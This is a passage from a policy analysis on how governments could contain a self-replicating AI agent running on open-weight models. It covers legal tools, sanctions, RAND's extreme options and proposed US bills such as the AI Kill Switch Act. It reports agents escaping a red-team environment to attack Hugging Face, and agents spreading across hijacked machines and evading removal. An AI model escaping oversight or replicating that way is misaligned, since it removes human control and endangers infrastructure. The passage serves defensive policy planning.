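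Even after a successful removal, an agent could return to a machine if the flaw it had used was still there. In May 2009, the security firm Symantec estimated that Conficker was still infecting 50,000 computers a day, some for the second time. Rule 41 authorizes warrants to search, seize and copy, with no mention of repairs, so it is doubtful that a warrant could let the FBI install a missing security update. In the KV Botnet operation, the FBI temporarily blocked cleaned routers from reconnecting to the botnet, but restarting a router removed the block. If the owner still did nothing, the FBI might have to clean the same machine several times.

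## What is left if hosts abroad refuse or removal fails?

The FBI's removal powers mostly stop at the border, so the PlugX operation cleaned only computers in the United States. Some copies of a widespread agent would run in other countries, on services that may ignore American requests. The remedies for that are mostly diplomatic and financial. Even where hosts cooperate, an agent may spread faster than anyone can remove it. For the most extreme cases of this, researchers have considered measures as drastic as shutting down the internet.

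### Asking another government for help

The formal route is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to use its legal powers to collect evidence or seize property. An American request goes from prosecutors to the Justice Department's international office, then to its counterpart abroad, and usually on to a local prosecutor and judge, who apply their own law. This often takes months. A White House review panel estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests. Even one month would be far too slow against an agent whose copies double in number every few days.

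Investigators have faster ways to secure records. Members of the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, keep contact points open around the clock and can ask each other to preserve data before sending a formal request. Britain and Australia also have agreements with the United States that let investigators send some orders for data directly to companies in the other country. These arrangements don't require hosts to shut anything down, and Russia and China aren't part of any of them.

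Police forces that already work together can do more because they can act at the same time, each under its own law, as French police and the FBI did against PlugX. In May 2026 European police, with support from the FBI, took down First VPN, a service that helped ransomware groups hide their origins. The United States imposed sanctions in July, in coordination with Britain, according to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026). Such a joint operation is probably the best option when the host is in a friendly country, but police would have to prepare it much faster than usual.

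### Hosts that shelter criminals

Some hosts, known as "bulletproof" hosts, make money by renting servers to criminals and protecting them from complaints and the police. In November 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia jointly sanctioned one such host, Media Land, based in St Petersburg (Willkie's *United States joins Australia and the United Kingdom to sanction Media Land*, 2025). Media Land and its affiliates had ignored abuse reports and requests from law enforcement, according to Crowdfund Insider's *US, UK, Australia Target Russian backed Cybercrime Infrastructure* (2026).

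American sanctions freeze any assets a host has under American jurisdiction and forbid Americans from doing business with it. This makes it harder for the host to get the network connections and hardware it needs, and to get paid. But its servers keep running as long as suppliers in other countries will deal with it.

The United States sanctioned Aeza, another Russian host, in July 2025. More than a year later, the non-profit Qurium published an investigation titled *AEZA infrastructure thrives despite sanctions*. Antipov (2026), in *Семь бед — один ребрендинг*, reports that investigators found Aeza's infrastructure operating under new names, and that it had grown from 6,400 internet addresses to 137,000 in four years. Much of that period came before the sanctions, so the growth doesn't measure their effect. Aeza's survival is still discouraging, because a host that can carry on under a new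 name can also keep an agent running.

For now, sanctions might work better against hosts that run large models than against hosts used by ransomware groups. Ransomware groups can use cheap, ordinary servers, while a large model needs expensive GPUs, which American export rules keep out of some countries.

### Blocking the traffic

If a host won't stop an agent, other networks can refuse to carry the host's traffic. Networks on the internet announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can reach, and an American carrier can ignore announcements for a hostile host's addresses or drop traffic from them. Without a court order, the government would probably have to ask carriers to do this voluntarily.

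Blocking works best against copies that rely on a model running abroad, because it cuts them off until they find another. It works less well against an agent that attacks from abroad, because the agent can relay its traffic through a VPN or an infected machine inside the United States. Blocking also cuts off the host's innocent customers.

### China and the weight publishers

China matters because its companies publish the strongest open-weight models. They can't switch off other people's copies, but they could share what they know about a model and cut off any agent that buys inference from them. Chinese authorities could also act against hosts in China. All of this would be easier if the two governments had a working line of contact.

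In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called it remarkable that the United States and China had gone more than two years without official talks on AI. Soon afterwards, in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. But public statements don't specify who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

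Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. An open-weight agent fits this description badly. If someone runs an altered Chinese model on a rented server in a third country, both governments may consider the model not their own, and someone else may hear about the incident first.

The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that in a climate of mistrust, governments could easily misinterpret AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation. In RAND's crisis exercise, run by Smith and colleagues, the players were also unsure whether China was behind an attack. A prompt denial from Beijing, backed by some technical evidence, would be useful even if China did nothing else.

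It is unclear how much further the two sides have gone. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that when the presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and for AI to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails, which Xinhua's account doesn't mention.

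Britain wants a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which it hopes to negotiate during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should stay out of the hands of bad actors. Two of these depend on a developer, and none commits a country to shutting down a rogue agent on servers in its territory.

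The G20 would be a good place to seek that commitment because Russia and China are both members. Even a promise to name a contact and answer urgent requests within a day would help. But Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable as obstacles. Responders therefore shouldn't count on having the compact soon.

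### RAND's three last resorts

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, has studied what the United States could do if an agent had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. Vermeer told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that people suggest "wild options" for such a crisis without considering whether they would work. Vermeer's paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone, quickly and with global effect. It deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre.

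The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead exploding high above the ground produces a burst of energy that induces voltages in wires and other conductors. At the peak field strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna would pick up

50,000 V/m × 0.01 m = 500 V,

which could destroy small electronic components connected to it. But only about 100,000 square kilometres beneath each explosion would receive more than three-quarters of the peak field. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would therefore take about 150 warheads.

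Even then, many of the agent's machines might survive. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse's field tenfold, and large computing centres may be especially well shielded. The electricity grid is more exposed, so the attack could cut off the public's power without destroying the agent. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable.

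Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but it would disrupt banking, industrial control systems, public safety and military operations. Vermeer considers three methods.

| Method | How it would work | Main obstacle | How the agent might get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | The largest carriers withdraw the routes that other networks use to reach them | Most of these carriers are probably outside the United States | Set up routes through smaller or private networks |
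| Domain names | The 12 organisations behind the internet's 13 root servers, which help turn names into addresses, shut them down | Three of the organisations are based abroad, and stored records would keep many lookups working for about a day | Connect by numerical address |
| Physical links | Operators disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links | Use whatever links remain |

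Vermeer thinks the domain name system might be the most practical target for an internet shutdown, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers are headquartered in the United States. Physically shutting down the whole internet is probably infeasible, but disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic.

None of these methods would remove the agent, and responders would have to search for it without the internet. A shutdown would mainly disrupt copies that depend on a remote model, and blocking that model's address would have much the same effect at a tiny fraction of the cost.

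Vermeer also considers releasing other AI systems against the agent. One kind, "digital vermin", would copy itself across the same machines and use up their processing power, leaving less for the agent. The vermin would also slow down the owners' work, which could be dangerous in a hospital. The other kind, a "hunter/killer" AI, would search for the agent and delete it. It could draw on whole data centres while the agent had to take computing power wherever it could find it, but to win, it might need so much independence that people could no longer control it.

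Vermeer judges these tools more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative. An early precedent, the 2003 worm Welchia, removed another worm, Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's patch, but its traffic overloaded networks. A modern version would also break into computers in other countries, whose governments might regard it as an attack.

The paper is a preliminary analysis, and the agents in the replication experiments were nowhere near dangerous enough to justify a pulse or a global shutdown. The paper's most practical conclusion is that governments would have better options if they had planned together in advance, because they could then take many local actions at about the same time, which would do much less damage than a single global one.

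### The president's power over networks

A president who wanted to shut down American networks would probably rely on section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which applies to wire communications in a state or threat of war. For wireless communications, a disaster or other national emergency is enough. In Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*, Jessica Rosenworcel, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, points out that the law doesn't require advance notice to Congress and that no president has directly applied it to the internet.

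In 2010 a Senate committee concluded that section 706 of the Communications Act would let the president shut down a network, according to *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*. But the law predates the internet, and it is unclear whether it covers data centres or root servers. A rogue agent with no government behind it is also hard to describe as a "threat of war". Still, the Act doesn't define "war" or "national emergency" in a way that would constrain a president, as JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) notes. A determined president might therefore act first and leave the courts to decide. The power would not extend to networks abroad.

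The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act, a 2020 bill, would have narrowed section 706, but it did not become law. According to Rep. Eshoo's office, it would have allowed the president to act only against an imminent and specific threat, using the least restrictive means, and required notice to congressional leaders within 12 hours. These limits would suit a response to a rogue agent well, because they would favour closing a single provider's connection over shutting down a whole network.

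### Living with the copies that remain

If removal fails and the extreme options are worse than the agent, the remaining choice is to accept that some copies will survive and make it harder for them to do damage. Governments already do this with ordinary malware. Millions of Conficker infections remained, but the world coped because the worm did relatively little.

Hardening means taking the precautions in CISA's November alert, keeping offline backups and making sure staff can run a water plant by hand. Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would toughen the rules for health, energy and water services, extend them to data centres and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes resilience central to a wider American strategy for advanced AI.

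Hardening is particularly attractive for open-weight models because it doesn't depend on controlling who has them. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that if defences could reliably stop even a superintelligent AI from doing harm, open models would no longer pose an existential risk. That condition is very demanding, but partial hardening would help against weaker agents.

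It would also slow their spread. For an agent that spreads by breaking into machines, the average number of new copies that each copy makes is roughly

attempts per day × chance of success × days before removal.

The population shrinks if each copy makes, on average, fewer than one new copy before it is shut down. Suppose a copy attacks five machines a day and survives for 20 days, making 100 attempts. Fewer than 1% of them must succeed for the population to shrink. If a copy on an uncooperative host survives for 200 days, the success rate has to stay below 0.1%. These figures are only illustrative, but hosts that shelter an agent make the job harder for defenders everywhere else.

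A small surviving population might be tolerable if it mostly stole money and computing power and someone tracked its size, but not if the copies had a realistic chance of shutting down a hospital or a power grid. Even one success in thousands of such attempts could kill people. The harm would also be uneven, since a large bank can afford much better defences than a school district.

Surviving agents could also become more capable, which Conficker could not do once its author was cut off. An agent might learn to replace its own model with a newer one by downloading new weights, as operators already can. A population that did little harm one year could then become dangerous the next without infecting any new machines. Governments that decided to live with surviving copies would therefore have to keep removing them where they could, and retest critical systems whenever a much stronger open-weight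 model came out.

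## Would the proposed laws reach an agent that no company runs?

The proposed laws mostly would not reach such an agent. The main bills before Congress in December 2026 impose duties on companies that develop large AI models or sell access to them. None appears to let an agency order an ordinary hosting provider to shut down a rogue agent. Some could still matter if the agent buys inference from a very large company, or if the law affects which weights companies publish.

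### Who could receive a shutdown order

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, is the proposal closest to a general off switch. Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, order a company to stop running a model, cut off some or all of its users, or shut the model down. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

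An order can go only to "the covered entity at issue", which must meet three tests. The model must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. The company must operate the model, or a system that includes it, and offer it to others through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The table applies these tests to the parties in an open-weight incident, assuming that the model meets the first.

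| Party | Operates the model? | Offers it to others as a service? | Earned $500 million from it? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher that only releases weights | No | Probably not | No | No |
| Publisher that also sells access | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Possibly, but it can stop only what runs on its own servers |
| Modifier who shares altered weights | Sometimes | Probably not | No | No |
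| Operator using an agent privately | Yes | No | No | No |
| GPU-rental firm | No, its customer does | No | No | No |
| Small model-access service | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Large cloud company selling access | Yes | Yes | Depends how revenue is counted | Possibly |
| Owner of a hacked machine | Unknowingly | No | No | No |

Posting weights for download probably isn't a "similar mechanism", because an interface and a hosted service both keep the model on the provider's machines. Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) reports an August interview in which Lieu accepted that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. He called them a difficult problem, since people can change a released model however they like, but left open adding them later to an "alert system".

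### Could a large cloud company be covered?

A large cloud company that sells access to an open model clearly operates it and offers it to others. Whether the bill covers the company depends on what "such technology" means in the revenue test. Suppose a company earns $200 million a year from Kimi and $4 billion from closed models it also serves. The bill would cover the company for Kimi if the test adds up revenue from all its covered models, but not if the test applies to each model separately.

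The second reading makes more sense of the bill. Revenue has to come from the previous calendar year, so on the first reading a model released in November 2026 could not qualify until 2027, and then only on its first weeks of sales. The newest models are usually the most capable, so on that reading the bill would miss the systems it was written for. A court might still prefer the first reading, because the text refers to "a covered technology" in the singular.

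If the bill covers the cloud company, the company would have to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that it or the Secretary had identified as risky. Officials who had recovered a distinctive line from the agent's instructions could therefore order the service to block every copy of the agent that sent that line, without first finding the accounts. But the agent could move to a smaller service that the bill doesn't cover.

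The cost test may exclude many of the models best suited to spreading. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed for training at 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a small piece of text. If a 27-billion-parameter model learned from 40 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), training would take

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

A data-centre GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 4.5 million hours for this, which would cost roughly $14 million at $3 an hour. Developers also use computing power for experiments and for generating training data, which might count, but the total could easily stay below $100 million. In Palisade's demonstration, a model of that size took control of three machines.

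### Incidents, deadlines and exemptions

An agent that nobody runs could cause a covered incident even if nobody could receive the order. The bill covers conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage. It also covers a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that "the developer or operator" did not intend. The word "or" is ambiguous when an operator tells an agent to spread, because the operator intended the goal, the publisher almost certainly didn't, and the bill doesn't specify whose intention matters. One example of loss of control, a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, hardly applies when the publisher has let anyone download them.

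The bill excludes red-teaming and other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face intrusion began in such a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. OpenAI could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left that environment.

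Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. That is far too long for an agent whose copies double every few days.

The bill also exempts anyone who operates a model, or offers it to others, only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. At present this changes little, since a hobbyist or a university won't earn $500 million from a model. It would matter if the government lowered the revenue threshold, because a student who lost control of an agent would still be exempt. An agent that earned money to pay for its own servers might not qualify, but the bill would apply to its operator only if the operator also met the other tests.

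### What the Secretary could change by rule

The Secretary would have to update the definitions of a covered company and covered technology within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that. Each time, the Secretary would have to consider "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". This is the bill's only direct reference to open release, and it does not specify whether publishing weights should make coverage more or less likely.

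The Secretary's most ambitious use of this power would be to cover weight publishers. But a covered company has to be able to shut its model down, and a publisher can't do that once people have copies. Covering them would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of covered models, and a court could well decide that Congress had not authorised such a ban. At the other extreme, the Secretary could exempt open models because their publishers can't comply.

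A better use would be to lower the revenue threshold for services that run open models for other people. These companies can stop inference, so they could obey an order. The change would close off some places an agent could move to. Small firms would object to the cost, which the Secretary also has to consider. A lower threshold still wouldn't reach a firm that only rents out GPUs, or an agent on stolen machines.

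### Will the bill pass?

The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and no amended text appears to have been published. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills expire. The politics are fairly favourable. House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair on November 18. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". If the bill fails, Lieu would be well placed to reintroduce it.

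### The other bills

The three other leading proposals would regulate what developers do before and after release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and find that under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations and could block dangerous models.

Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act began in July as a joint bill with Rep. Jay Obernolte. Supporters meant it for a "handful of companies", according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Trahan, 2026) lists the companies' duties under that version, which include a published safety framework, an annual audit and plans for responding to incidents. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a developer's model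 will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An agent that did small amounts of damage in thousands of places might not meet that definition, unless regulators treated the whole outbreak as one incident. Trahan released an outline of a revised version on November 19, but the bill text was still unpublished a week later.

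Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. That could be a powerful control on open weights if "release" legally includes publishing them. But the regulator couldn't use the licence to recall a model it had already approved and people had downloaded.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors also promise "targeted emergency authority" against models that pose a serious and immediate danger, in Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues expect the Commerce Secretary to get this power almost immediately, while most of the bill would take effect after 18 months. An emergency halt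 could stop a company from publishing weights or serving a model, but it would also have to bind hosts to affect an agent that has its own copy of the weights.

An older bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), deals with open release most directly. Sen. Josh Hawley introduced the bill, which would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. It defines "deploy" to include releasing an open-source system, wording that had already appeared in the U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The 2025 bill also counts anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system as a developer, so it could cover someone who fine-tunes a model and shares the result. Deploying a system without taking part in the programme would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

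Hawley's bill is weaker than those penalties suggest. A developer has to take part in testing and hand over materials such as code and weights on request, but it doesn't have to pass. It could cooperate, receive an alarming report and publish the weights anyway. The bill also sets a high computing threshold for the models it covers, and the Energy Secretary could change that definition only if Congress approved by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Small models may improve faster than Congress can approve a change.

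| Proposal | Effect on publishing weights | Effect on an agent running alone |
|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act | None as written | None, unless it uses a covered company's service |
| FRONTIER Act | Documents and audits; the revision adds a power to block | Documents may help investigators |
| MONITOR Act | Could require approval first | No direct effect |
| SAFE AI Act | Government tests and a possible block | Victims might be able to sue the developer |
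| Risk Evaluation Act | Illegal unless the developer takes part in testing | Recommended containment protocols, but no power to use them |

### Testing or limiting models before release

After an open model is released, a legal duty on its publisher can no longer prevent copies, so testing before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that companies decide how far voluntary commitments go.

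The government already exercises some control over closed releases. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI began with a limited preview of new models at the government's request, and the administration then cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch in July. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models a month before the Hugging Face attack. Officials could later reverse either decision but not the release of a model's weights, which is a good reason to review open-weight releases at least as carefully.

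The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposed framework under which CAISI had to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could release them anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. Such a rule guarantees testing before release only if CAISI has enough staff to meet its deadlines. Open models also take longer to test properly, because evaluators need to find out what a model can do after someone has trained its refusals away.

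Open-model advocates have more basic objections. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models*, written about the EU's AI Act, argues that open models give more people fair access to the technology and let the developers and researchers closest to a problem decide how to use them. If only a few companies may offer powerful models, those companies face less competition. The security argument for open models has become stronger since then, because a rule that had kept models like GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face's staff would have slowed their analysis of the July attack. Courts have also treated source code as speech, and a ban on publishing weights would probably be challenged on that basis.

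Foreign releases are a bigger practical problem. An American licence would not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi in China. Congress could forbid American repositories and cloud companies from carrying it, and officials were debating restrictions on Chinese open models in August. But people could download the weights elsewhere, and an agent on stolen machines would ignore the ban. Each foreign release also weakens the case for blocking an American model of similar ability, since an attacker could use the foreign one instead.

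These objections are strong against a permanent ban but weaker against a short delay. Congress could require a company to offer a powerful model as a hosted service for, say, 30 days before publishing its weights. Testers and outside researchers could look for dangerous behaviour while the company could still withdraw the model. Moonshot voluntarily waited twelve days with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Publishers would lose some sales and independence, and the rule would not stop a publisher abroad from releasing weights immediately, but legitimate users would still get the model.

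### Duties on operators

Congress could put duties on whoever runs an agent, since that person chooses its instructions, gives it keys and can limit what it spends. The law might require operators of powerful agents to keep a working off switch, record where each copy runs and tell the government quickly if they lose control. The duties would apply whether the model was American or Chinese, and publishers would remain free to release weights.

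Such a duty is hard to enforce against people who are hard to find. Criminals would ignore it, and the operator of the MJ Rathbun agent stayed anonymous with ordinary precautions. People download a single open model millions of times a month, so registering every operator would be a huge and mostly useless task. Detailed duties would also weigh most heavily on small firms and hobbyists whose agents do nothing dangerous.

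The duty to report a loss of control seems the most worthwhile part of the proposed laws. A careless operator may hold the keys or logs that investigators most need, but might stay quiet for fear of prosecution. A law could offer some protection to operators who reported within a day and helped with the response, and punish those who hid the loss of control. A reporting duty would not help with deliberate attacks.

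### Emergency orders to hosts

An order to hosting providers would address the gap most directly, since federal agencies generally can't compel a shutdown without a court. California's failed SB 1047 offers some precedent for including hosting providers in AI law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the bill would have put duties on companies that supply computing power, whereas two later state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, bind only model developers.

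Congress could reasonably start from the Kill Switch Act and add a second kind of order that applied to any company running a copy of a specified agent or selling it inference, regardless of the company's revenue or the model's training cost. It could borrow definitions from a model statute by Ball, a policy analyst, which treats publishing weights and serving a model over the internet as separate modes of distribution. With that distinction, a company's duties would match what it can control.

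Officials could use the power too broadly. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. These questions are harder with hosts, because an order could cut off thousands of customers who have nothing to do with the agent.

The Kill Switch Act answers them only partly. DHS would decide, with advice from two other officials. A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force, and the request would fail automatically if DHS didn't reply within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Its customers would have no such right and would receive notice only where practicable. That may be tolerable if the order suspends one developer's model for a few days, but a hospital whose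 servers were shut down by mistake would need a much faster remedy.

Officials recently stretched an export law to fit an AI emergency. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu complains that the Commerce Department had to use the law "awkwardly" against Anthropic's models, and he presents the bill as a clearer process. A sceptic could conclude instead that an administration with a broad shutdown power will find new uses for it.

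A narrower law would address much of this concern. CISA or the FBI could issue the order, but it would lapse after two or three days unless a judge extended it. It would cover only copies that investigators had identified from specific evidence, such as a key or an address, not every copy of a public model. Officials would have to show that the agent was spreading or doing serious harm and that its operator could not or would not stop it. Hosts would pause machines before deleting anything, and their customers could appeal. These limits would cause some delay, and the order still wouldn't bind hosts abroad. But hosts would probably comply faster with a limited order, particularly if the law also protected them from lawsuits for obeying in good faith.

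### A standing federal response team

These powers will help only if somebody can identify the agent and tell hosts what to look for. A small on-call team led by CAISI and the FBI could do this under existing law, so it doesn't raise the questions about speech, competition or abuse that the other options do. It could also start sooner than any licensing system. The president could create the team without Congress, but a statute could give it a stable budget, faster hiring and clear permission to share evidence between agencies.

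The existing bills cover only parts of a response to a rogue agent. Hawley's bill would have the Energy Department recommend containment protocols, and Lieu's would have CISA publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days. Neither bill appears to create a group that would carry out the response.

Sceptics can fairly object that a team with no power over private machines would mostly write advice, which is a reason to combine the team with the power to issue orders to hosts. They can also fairly object that specialists would leave if no major outbreak came for years. That is less of a concern than it would have been a year earlier, because in the meantime the team could work on the AI-assisted attacks that CISA already handles.

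### Liability

Liability is the only one of these options designed to compensate victims. It also gives companies a reason to prevent harms that no regulator has thought of. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI companies, which would probably require a victim to show that the company was careless.

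If a publisher of open weights had to pay for anything that any copy did, it would face an unlimited risk that it couldn't reduce after release, and few American companies would publish a strong model on those terms. A duty of care is easier to defend. A publisher that had tested altered versions of its model and reported the results, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, could show that it had taken reasonable steps, but one that ignored obvious dangers might have to pay.

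Alterations also make it harder to establish who caused the harm. Ball's model statute would treat anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the new version, which would move responsibility towards the person who removed the safeguards. That seems fair, but both the modifier and the operator may be anonymous or have no money. Victims might do better against a host that ignored a detailed warning, since it had a chance to stop the harm and is more likely to be able to pay. In the hardest case, where the publisher is foreign, the operator is unknown and the copies are on stolen machines, a victim may have nobody to sue.
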